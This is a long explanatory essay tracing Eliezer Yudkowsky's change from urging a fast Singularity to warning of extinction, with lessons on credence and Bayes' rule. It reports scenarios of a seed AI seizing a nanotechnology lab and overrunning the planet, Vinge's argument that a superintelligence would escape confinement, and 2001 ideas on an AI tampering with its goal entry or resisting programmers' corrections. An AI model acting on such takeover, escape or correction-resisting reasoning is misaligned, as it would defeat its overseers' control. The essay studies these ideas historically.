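# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Turn from Transhumanist Optimism to Warning of AI Extinction, and How to Weigh a Thinker's Change of Mind

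## The people, ideas and terms behind the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). As a teenager he urged humanity to create minds greater than its own as soon as it could. In *Sites*, a message sent on 18 November to an email forum called the extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a new web page with an "Interim Meaning of Life" in it: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He now holds that creating such minds with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On 16 September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

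Both statements concern the same event. In Yudkowsky's early usage, "Singularity" meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The "it" of the book's title is superintelligence, a mind that greatly surpasses the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. The two sentences do not in themselves contradict each other, because the 1996 one is an instruction and the 2025 one is a conditional forecast. The conflict is between the beliefs behind them about how the event would go. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a reply on the same list fifteen days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the minds on the far side of the Singularity would be ethical and would not kill us. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, claim nearly the opposite, calling human extinction the expected outcome if researchers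 build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

People can draw opposite lessons from a change like this. One is that someone who gives up a hope they had organised their life around may have found very good reasons to. The other is that someone who was once certain and wrong may be so again. Both readings have some merit, and choosing between them takes some facts about the person, some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

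### Yudkowsky, the institute and their influence

Yudkowsky grew up in Chicago in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family, left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, and then taught himself. The science journalist John Horgan, introducing an interview in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, called him a stubbornly original theorist whose writing had the arrogance of someone never tempered by formal education. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he posted the 1996 announcement and had just turned forty-six when the book came out, so the early texts are limited evidence of his judgement as an adult. Because he has no degrees, outsiders have no academic record to go by and have to rely on his arguments and on how his earlier claims turned out.

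In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) laid out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Within weeks, the plan carried a notice that much of it was out of date because of the new institute and "fundamental shifts in AI strategy".

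The institute's original purpose is less clear than its founding date. According to some later accounts, it was meant to speed up the development of AI. The purpose on its tax form for the years 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI", with a deliberate capital F, was Yudkowsky's term for AI designed so that its goals are good for people. The two accounts can both be right, since a group may want to build AI quickly and also want its goals to be good for people. The form doesn't establish what the founders thought in July 2000, because American charities file it yearly, after the period it covers, and the wording could easily have been written after the institute was founded.

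The institute's later filings show it moving away from building AI itself. From 2007 its stated mission was still to develop a safe, self-modifying general AI, but now also included research and community-building. In 2010 the mission was to develop "the theory and particulars" of such a system and to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology. By 2013 the aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build one itself only "as necessary". On 30 January 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), having just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. These filings are useful because they are dated, but as an organisation's formal statements they reveal little about how confident any one person was in these views.

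Yudkowsky's opinion matters much more because people have acted on it. *The end is nigh* (2025), a review in The Spectator, calls the book a blend of third-rate science fiction and bad geopolitics, but describes Yudkowsky as among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously and credits him with helping to introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder. It also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision" to start that company. A critic has no motive to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence. Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an author note that presents him as a founding researcher of the alignment field, should be read with more caution because Hachette sells the book.

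Other evidence also shows Yudkowsky's reach. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a website on human rationality that became the main meeting place of the rationalist movement. That December, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited him and mentioned Friendly AI for the first time. An essay he wrote for TIME in March 2023 led to discussion in the White House briefing room, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, TIME's introduction to its list of influential people in AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book appeared, reports that the book became a bestseller and that Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in the chambers of Congress.

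Some of this influence worked against his later purpose. Transformer's *Book Review* tells the story as a Greek tragedy: Yudkowsky set out to build a superhuman mind, became frightened, began to warn people, and found that talk of AI's power excited them as well as alarming them. Both kinds of influence explain why people ask how much weight his change of mind deserves, but neither has any bearing on whether he is right, since widely read people have often been wrong about the future.

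### What the early texts took for granted

The extropians list was a discussion forum for transhumanists, who hold that technology should be used to take people far beyond present limits of lifespan, intelligence and ability. They discussed extending life and raising intelligence as practical projects. One of the two pages Yudkowsky announced in November 1996 was a guide to enhancing the human mind with the technology of the day. He later started two mailing lists of his own, a Singularitarian list in March 1999 and then SL4, whose first email dates from February 2000. Much of his early writing circulated through these lists.

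On his personal website, Yudkowsky presents transhumanism as ordinary humanism without a special case for old age. Most people agree that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad. He says many professional ethicists think this reverses at some advanced age, and he sees no reason why it should. His argument is about what to want and leaves open which machines would deliver it, so someone who accepts it can think AI is either harmless or lethal.

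The belief that machines might deliver it quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Today the phrase means rapid growth in capability that comes from AI improving AI. The argument's weak point is the assumption that improvement would be explosive. Even if a machine can improve its own design, progress will slow if improvements become harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them. Good also said that the machine would be the last invention humans need make only if it were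 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who retell the argument tend to drop. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The idea of a "seed AI" makes Good's process into an engineering plan. A seed AI is a system that starts below human level and is meant to improve itself past it. Its builders would not need to know how to write a superintelligence, only a program good enough at rewriting itself to become one. The outcome would depend heavily on the first program's goals, which were the concern of Friendly AI. Most of what Friendly AI covered is now called alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour what its makers intend. Alignment is a slightly wider term, since makers can intend things that are bad for people.

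The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge supplied the word "Singularity". His paper *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence by one of four routes: a single computer, a large network together with its users, an intimate link between human and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. Three of these depend on better hardware, and Vinge used the steady progress of hardware to estimate a date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working beyond that point. Science-fiction writers, he reported, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

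Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could be dangerous and hard to prevent. He expected competition between states and firms to drive its development even if every government feared it. He did not believe anyone could keep a mind like that confined. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, he argued, it would find a way out, and rules strict enough to hold it would leave it weaker than its rivals. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result and suggested that it might not be the worst. He thought people could still choose the starting conditions, but admitted that it might be hard to tell which choices would help.

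So the danger was in print three years before Yudkowsky's announcement, in one of the best-known papers on the event he wanted to hasten. His later change of mind therefore can't be explained by saying that nobody had thought of the risk in 1996. It took more than the idea that superhuman machines might wipe us out to change his mind.

The opaque wall is a problem for optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike. In 1996 Yudkowsky announced a page meant to impress on readers how utterly incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be. If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that such minds would treat us well, or that they would not. A confident forecast in either direction needs an argument for why we can predict this much about minds we can't understand, and a fair reader should ask for one from both the young Yudkowsky and the older one.

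### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Weighing a change of mind is easier with terms for degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Odds express the same information as a ratio, the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the credence again. Odds also make differences near certainty easier to see. For example, credences of 0.9 and 0.99 are odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1.

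Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a credence. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, the probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(not-H) × P(E given not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

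A person wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night (the numbers here are invented). The forecast was fairly dry, so their credence in rain is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The pavement outside is wet, as it would be after 90 per cent of rainy nights and, because of dew or a neighbour's hose, 15 per cent of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 6 to 4, or a new credence of 0.6.

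Now suppose the council washes this street before dawn, so the pavement is wet 90 per cent of the time whether or not it has rained. The likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the credence stays at 0.2. Wet pavement is no longer evidence of rain, because it is equally likely either way.

The conclusion also depends on the starting credence. Someone who had seen a worse forecast and began at 0.5 would, on the unwashed street, end at odds of 6 to 1, a credence of about 0.86. The two people agree about how strongly the wet pavement supports rain but still disagree about how likely rain is. Readers who come to Yudkowsky with different views of AI will likewise end with different credences, whatever account of his biography they read.

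Here the claim is that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, and the observation is that Yudkowsky, who once expected superintelligence to be good for us, now makes that claim. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable such a change of mind is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the change if the claim is false is harder to estimate, because people also change their minds through temperament, the company they keep, or error. Yudkowsky would probably accept this method, since he published a popular introduction to Bayesian reasoning in 2003. Horgan credits one of his essays with making Bayes' theorem seem clear, or at least with giving the illusion of clarity.

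### The order of work

This arithmetic is useful only once we know what happened, so the dated documents come first. Memory and retelling make a life seem tidier than it was, and the differing accounts of why the institute began show how soon that starts. The next step is to separate the claims that changed from those that did not. A reversal means going from asserting a claim to denying it. Someone can reverse their belief that superintelligence will be kind and still believe that it is coming soon.

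The next step is to estimate the likelihood ratio, meaning whether the reversal favours the newer view, and by how much, given the reasons for it. The thinker's forecasts need a separate check, because someone can have good reasons for leaving a position and still predict badly. The reader then corrects for overconfidence, since a thinker who has been nearly sure of two opposed views may state credences that are too extreme on any subject. The last step is to decide how far the thinker's current estimate should move a reader who can also examine the arguments directly.

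## What Yudkowsky argued from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky made two separate arguments in his early writing for reaching superintelligence quickly. In 1996 he argued that a mind smarter than ours would know better than we do what is worth doing, so the most useful thing people can do is create one. The plan he published in 2000 relies mainly on the dangers of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He expected people to destroy the world with it soon unless a superintelligence arrived in time to stop them. Someone who believes in objective value might want superintelligence even in a world without weapons, while fear of nanotechnology might lead someone to gamble on an AI they don't trust because they expect something worse without it.

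### The argument from value

In his message of November 1996, Yudkowsky said to hurry but did not explain why. He gave his reasoning on 3 December, after a member of the extropians list who signed as Twirlip had asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, since to Twirlip the meaning of a chicken's life was "to feed me".

His answer began with the observation that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop their nose itching. If there is a tissue within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so a mind does better if it can ask what each of its goals is for. People who keep asking mostly end up at wants that evolution or upbringing gave them without any justification. Yudkowsky thought a much smarter mind would question every goal automatically and form the idea of a goal that justifies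 itself. He called such a goal the Meaning of Life and expected it, like a first cause, not to depend on anyone's point of view.

Put into steps, in wording that is not his own, the argument runs:

1. Smarter minds see better what is worth doing.
2. If anything has objective value, a superintelligence will find it and act on it.
3. If nothing has objective value, we lose nothing that matters, whatever a superintelligence does.
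4. So people should create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

Smarter minds can better see what is worth doing only if there are truths about what is worth doing. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that a smart mind would look for a self-justifying goal, but no reason to think it would find one. He hadn't found one himself, so he settled for an "Interim Meaning", which was to discover the real meaning through the Singularity. He believed that our lives have meaning, and wrote that this belief was not all faith but that the rest of his case for it was unpublished.

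Yudkowsky at first put a condition on his claim that a superintelligence would act on what it found. A "Power", his word for a superintelligence, would be ethical if the Meaning could override its built-in goals. A few lines later he dropped the condition and concluded that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He never explained why knowing what is good would make a mind do it. He even thought it dangerous to build in rules like the Laws of Robotics, because they might backfire.

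He accepted the third step in full. If our lives have no objective meaning, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care if we "get ground up for spare atoms". His argument therefore included the possibility of human extinction from the start.

Nothing in the December message supports the words "as fast as possible". If a superintelligence will find the right answer whenever it arrives, the only harm from waiting is whatever harm occurs in the meantime. An argument for speed therefore has to show that delay is harmful. Yudkowsky made that argument in the plan, citing the 150,000 people who die each day and the threat of nanotechnology.

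### The doubts of 1998

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to show that an AI that knew what was good would act on it. He imagined an AI with some arbitrary goals and others that it had reasoned its way to. As the AI rewrote itself, he argued, it could always work out the reasoned goals again, but an arbitrary goal that faded would never come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the reasoned goals were certain to win, at least in any seed AI that people could design. Even without such a level, he thought they were nearly certain to win. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with essentially arbitrary goals.

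This assumes that an AI would treat a lack of justification as a reason to drop a goal. An AI that judged each proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had would have a reason to keep them, however arbitrary they were. Yudkowsky pointed out that intelligent people have often replaced evolution's goals with their own. But that is weak evidence about programs, which may not share the human dislike of having goals for no reason.

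In the same essay he withdrew the reassurance of 1996. He wrote that he had promised ethical Powers without realising how little he understood the word, or that the highest good might require "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". Our fate would depend on whether superintelligences needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said the arguments changed monthly.

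On 7 September that year, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out taking people apart. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probability of such an outcome varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He argued that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it was so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.

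By September 1998, Yudkowsky had already recognized that superintelligence might cause human extinction, and he thought creating it might be worthwhile even if people died out. He was confident in what superintelligence would value, but he had lost much of his confidence that people would survive it.

In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped the ultimate good would turn out to be an "Apotheosis" in which every human being could keep growing in mind and character forever. But he kept this hope separate from his duty to serve the ultimate good, whatever it was. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". People who created successors without becoming them might not survive.

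### Does meaninglessness cancel out?

The idea that we lose nothing if nothing matters has a mathematical form. In February 1999 Yudkowsky explained it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starting from an AI with no goals at all. In slightly different notation, let p be the probability that at least one goal has value, and V(a) the value of an action a if so. If no goal has value, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then:

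p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a)

As long as p is above zero, it scales the value of every action equally, so it can't change which action is best. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without believing it. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show which actions have a high V(a). Yudkowsky thought that general habits of reasoning would begin to identify them. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so even an AI that didn't know its goal would have a reason to think.

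A month later Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that this left out a possibility. Goals might have value to one agent and not to another. Let p now be the probability of objective value, s the probability that value is relative to the agent, and S(a) the value of the action to the person choosing. The sum becomes:

p × V(a) + s × S(a) + (1 − p − s) × 0

The new term doesn't cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5 and s is 0.3, and that creating an AI which takes Fabulich apart scores 10 objectively but −100 for him. The total is 5 − 30 = −25. If doing nothing scores zero, he should oppose the AI. Fabulich concluded that the AI could be correct to like such an outcome while he was also correct to dislike it, and that he should then not support creating the AI.

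Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the section in question was out of date. He had separated the AI's goal system from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This may save the design, but it removes the reason for anyone else to want it, because people would still have to ask whether the option that is best to the AI is also good for them.

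Bostrom had meanwhile proposed that, as a precaution, makers give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and later let them revise it. If there was an objective morality, the machines would discover it and change. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept this as the outcome of a debate, but preferred to explain benefits and dangers to the AI and let it derive its goals from that knowledge. He worried that a conflict between a built-in goal and the AI's own reasoned version of it might drive the AI insane. He also wanted the AI to be cautious about changing its own goals, because failure would mean "unbounded catastrophe". By early 1999 he had thought about the goals of AI, but he trusted the AI's reasoning more than anything its makers might impose.

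### How fast the change would come

Yudkowsky also expected superintelligence to follow quickly once an AI came near the human level. The transhumanist philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky answered that a program's intelligence depends on its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. He argued that a smarter program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it smarter still.

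Whether an AI that improves itself stalls or keeps improving depends on how much further gain each gain in intelligence produces. In a simplified model, suppose each gain is g times as large as the one before. If the first gain is 1, the total is 1 + g + g² and so on. If g is one half, the total never passes 2 and the AI stalls. If g is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and the AI keeps improving until something else stops it.

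He conceded that More had a case, since all humans have much the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general tend to get stuck at that level. But he answered that people don't rewire their own brains, so the human level is little evidence about a program that can rewrite itself. He expected an AI to stall below the human level, because it didn't understand its own architecture, and then to pass that level quickly. He called his essay a series of educated guesses. If an AI did get stuck at the human level, he thought it would break through within ten years.

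In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) turned this into an hour-by-hour scenario in *>H*. A future Singularity Institute borrows the planet's spare computing power for a day and starts a seed AI on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time, the AI breaks through its bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself. At 10 it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by 11 its self-copying machines are spreading through the atmosphere. The Singularity occurs across the planet at 2 p.m., with "No time to panic". Six months earlier, the institute announced an AI test but avoided the word "Singularity". The breakthrough shows on a screen in a single room, and nobody else has any say in it.

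### Outrunning nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced to the list a plan to bring something like this about, with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky, 2000, in *SITE*).

The date came from the race with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that had helped prevent nuclear war, and that the new weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack. His forecast of near-certain disaster had a serious gap, though, because he found it difficult to picture the descent into chaos and couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through.

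To choose among the routes to superhuman intelligence, several of which Vinge had listed in 1993, Yudkowsky considered which technology could win the race. He estimated when each would arrive at the current pace if none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020. For nanotechnology he had put even odds at 2012, but now thought the date might be 2010 or earlier. Copying human minds into computers would take until 2040, too late to help. AI was also behind nanotechnology, but he judged it comparatively easy to speed up.

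His rule for such choices was to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth S, nanowar is worth −N, and everything else is worth zero, the two actions are worth 0.5S − 0.3N and 0.45S − 0.2N. The first, riskier action is better only if S is more than twice N. Yudkowsky admitted that in practice he had never done the arithmetic and relied on rough proportions.

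The weakness of this calculation is that it gives every kind of Singularity the same value. If some superintelligences would kill everyone, hurrying AI along may also make that outcome more likely, so the calculation needs a separate term for it. Yudkowsky did consider the view that minds which began as human would be nicer than minds which began as AI. He advised even people who held that view not to sabotage AI, because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

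He defined failure with the same priorities, as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so prevented the Singularity for good. He added that most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that billions of deaths in a war would probably count as at least a partial failure. But human extinction would not strictly have been a failure if a superintelligence survived. He proposed survival stations in space in case nanotechnology came first, to preserve the species even if the people who planned the stations died.

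His plan for building AI began with a new programming language and a free, open-source AI framework, which he hoped would attract volunteers and start an industry. He expected the framework to take four years to gain many users, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic" and left six years for everything else. At the end, a seed AI would use a basement laboratory to develop full nanotechnology, probably in a couple of days. He was relying for rescue on the technology he most feared, but he expected the mind controlling it to be better than ours. The nanomachines would spread until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

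### Resisting and evading regulation

In the plan, Yudkowsky concluded that if weapons that could end the world were ten years away, a law that slowed AI down would make the danger worse. He told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. "We may need to go underground", he wrote. He thought a complete and enforceable ban in the United States was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. But he thought lesser laws might still force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China, so it should keep copies of its materials offshore. If a complete ban did pass, programmers could submit their code anonymously and in encrypted form.

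He also had a more general reason, a maxim that trying to suppress a technology "only inflicts more damage". He applied it to AI, arguing that supporters should neither speed up nor try to prevent uses that would cause mass unemployment. The race was the stronger reason for his hostility to regulation, and anyone who stops believing in the race loses that reason.

The plan's safest path relied on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the Singularity or believing in it, though Yudkowsky doubted that this was possible. He said writers could leave the most shocking parts out of an introduction, but they must not lie or use people's hopes of Apotheosis to convince them that there were no risks.

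Yudkowsky still opposed stopping AI after he began working on making it safe. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical work on designing a benevolent AI, he put a minus sign beside "Relinquishment" (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside "Selective Support" (Yudkowsky, 2001).

### How the early record can mislead

The dates in these texts are easy to misuse because some are hopes, some are targets and only some are forecasts. The clearest forecast about AI, from 2001, was that the institute's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel (2022) quotes it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's record.

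| Source | Date given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, October 1999 | 8 January 2008 for the Singularity | Hope |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | 2010, if work starts soon | Target |
| Yudkowsky, plan as revised in April 2001 | 2010 for a seed AI, preferably 2005 | Target |
| Yudkowsky, plan as revised in April 2001 | 2020 for AI at the current pace | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, plan as revised in April 2001 | Even odds of nanotechnology by 2010 or earlier | Forecast |
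| Garfinkel, quoting a 2001 text | 2005 to 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Forecast |

Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that its target was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. It is unfair to count that target, or the hoped-for afternoon in January 2008, as a failed prediction, but the 2001 guess was a prediction and can fairly be judged as one.

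Summaries can also be mistaken for quotations. Garfinkel's heading for the 2001 guess includes the words "a substantial chance of building AGI (artificial general intelligence) before 2010", but that wording is Garfinkel's, and the range Yudkowsky gave extended ten years past 2010. Garfinkel also quotes a 1999 passage in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". That date was for nanotechnology, not human extinction, so "he predicted extinction by 2010" would misquote Yudkowsky. Still, the nanotechnology guess sounds much more confident than the even odds in the plan. Garfinkel acknowledges picking unfavourable examples and not reading all the texts in full.

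Yudkowsky's own recollections need the same care. In 2008 he wrote blog posts about his younger self that retold the argument from value more neatly than his 1996 messages had. The posts are evidence of what he remembered, and it would be a mistake to quote them as his words from 1996 or 1997.

Some early texts survive mainly in later versions. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 27 May 2001, is a widely shared copy of the essay Yudkowsky announced in November 1996. By 1998 he had written that he got "large chunks" of the original wrong, so a line from the 2001 copy may not date from 1996. The passages he pasted into his message of 3 December 1996 are safer evidence of what he wrote that year. They include a definition of smartness and an account of a leap after which a mind could take in all human knowledge in a flash, as we take in a picture.

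A mirror site, which copies other sites' pages, preserves the plan as it stood on 25 April 2001, almost sixteen months after its release. The January 2000 announcement listed a section called "Dealing with opposition", so the plan covered the subject from the start, but the wording about evading regulation is certain only for the later date. The October 1999 scenario had depended on running the seed AI across the internet. The mirrored copy drops that idea, partly because such a project would be a tempting target for regulators. Yudkowsky mentions cutting sections from "a previous draft", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that he changed his mind before the release.

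What these texts leave out is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. The plan recommended milder documents for newcomers and fuller ones for readers who followed the links, although he hadn't yet rewritten his own sites that way. In 1996 he ended his mailing list messages with a disclaimer that, unless otherwise specified, he was not telling readers everything he knew. By September 1998 he had changed "know" to "think I know" in the disclaimer.

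## Why Yudkowsky came to see AI as a danger, 2000 to 2003

In 2000 Yudkowsky still believed that any superintelligence would do what was right. He later wrote that by the end of 2002 he had decided his early design for one would have killed everyone for nothing, and had put off writing an AI until he understood the problem better. The fullest account of the years between is a series of autobiographical posts he wrote in 2008 for the blog Overcoming Bias. The website Read the Sequences hosts the edited versions, which later went into a book.

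### A backup plan in case nothing mattered

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky traces the change to a thought he had in 2000. He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right, so nobody could have a good reason to fight over it. Then he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could quickly answer from his premises that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with that preference would still have a reason to support a rival project, which would create the conflict he thought he had ruled out. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret what he was funding.

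Yudkowsky asked how a programmer would write a fallback morality into an AI, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He meant this as a small repair to a theory he thought nearly perfect, and had no idea how hard the problem was. He later thought his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because once he was working out how a program could hold a moral goal, he could no longer rely on a mysterious rightness that the AI would find for itself.

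The question was less new than this account suggests. Fabulich had made almost the same point to him in March 1999, and Bostrom had proposed a similar safeguard. Yudkowsky mentions neither of them in the post. Perhaps he took the objection seriously only when it applied to someone he knew and owed something to.

Friendly AI therefore began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", as Yudkowsky put it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. Having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt his original theory. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 per cent chance, without feeling that the project was lost. These figures look more like illustrations of a gradual concession than estimates he recorded at the time. Even so, 10 per cent would have been a real change from his near-certainty in 1998.

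His strategy changed much less than his beliefs. He dropped the idea of a huge open-source project that would try every approach at once, but he still wanted the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. He had made a similar adjustment before. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on Read the Sequences, he recalls realising in 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology could wipe out intelligent life on Earth, and concluding that AI had to come first, which was already his plan. He later faulted himself for conceding points so gradually that no single concession was big enough to make him rethink the plan.

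### What he thought the risk was in 2001

Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work, on 15 June 2001. In it, he used Bostrom's term "existential risk" for an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He wrote that most forms of unfriendly AI would be existential risks, and noted that Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in probability among eleven sudden disasters that could cause extinction. He still expected an AI to improve itself extremely fast, and he advised designers to assume that they would have to avoid unrecoverable errors on the first try.

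Much of the work is about how to build an AI that would let people correct its goals. An AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever its internal entry for "Friendliness" contains could succeed by replacing the entry with something easier. If its goal is instead a fixed description, it has no reason to cheat this way, but it will resist programmers who try to fix a mistake in the description. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat Friendliness as something outside itself, its current description of Friendliness as probably correct, and the programmers' statements as evidence about what Friendliness is.

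In his example, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting a description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, so the chance that the plan is Friendly is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The AI has a reason to reduce its uncertainty about the description, so it should seek information from its programmers and avoid anything that would cut it off from them. This works only if the AI accepts their statements as evidence, and a young AI would have learned to do so from the same programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but replied that there is nothing wrong with a circular assurance if it is true. The first version of the AI would still have to be good enough to notice if the assurance was false.

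Yudkowsky gave no overall probability of failure. He hoped to "win cleanly, safely", without coming near the first of his safety margins, though he also said that as a professional paranoid he expected everything to go wrong at once. He thought Friendliness might require deep understanding, but he expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. He evidently thought the problem was dangerous to get wrong but solvable with the people and ideas already available.

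His case for going ahead required only that the risk be lower than that of the alternatives. He worried that people would choose badly because they found every such risk equally unacceptable. They might prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, with a supposed 5 per cent chance of no risk, to facing a 20 per cent risk for certain. But the total risk of the first option is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times that of the second.

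He also thought delay would make things worse. As computers get faster, people need less skill to build an AI, and eventually they might create one by accident, but faster computers don't obviously make it easier to give an AI good goals. This is a good reason to start Friendly AI research early, but it is a reason to start building the AI early only if that research is nearly finished.

Yudkowsky opposed regulation partly because he expected legislators to demand "unbreakable" rules like Asimov's Laws of Robotics. He didn't believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He thought a ban would give the lead to countries or groups that cared less about safety. He wrote that before anyone claimed they could turn the whole world away from computing, he would like to see them get rid of nuclear weapons as a test case.

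### The idea of an optimization process

Yudkowsky says the decisive moment came when he understood what he calls an optimization process. He describes it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening* dates to 25 September 2008. In 2002 he had written a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, on how natural selection produced the human mind. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft online, pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked very like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design was probably too difficult for human engineers, because they wouldn't be able to understand it while building it. He later called this an excuse, arguing that people who really understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, just as people who understand flight know that a flying machine doesn't need feathers.

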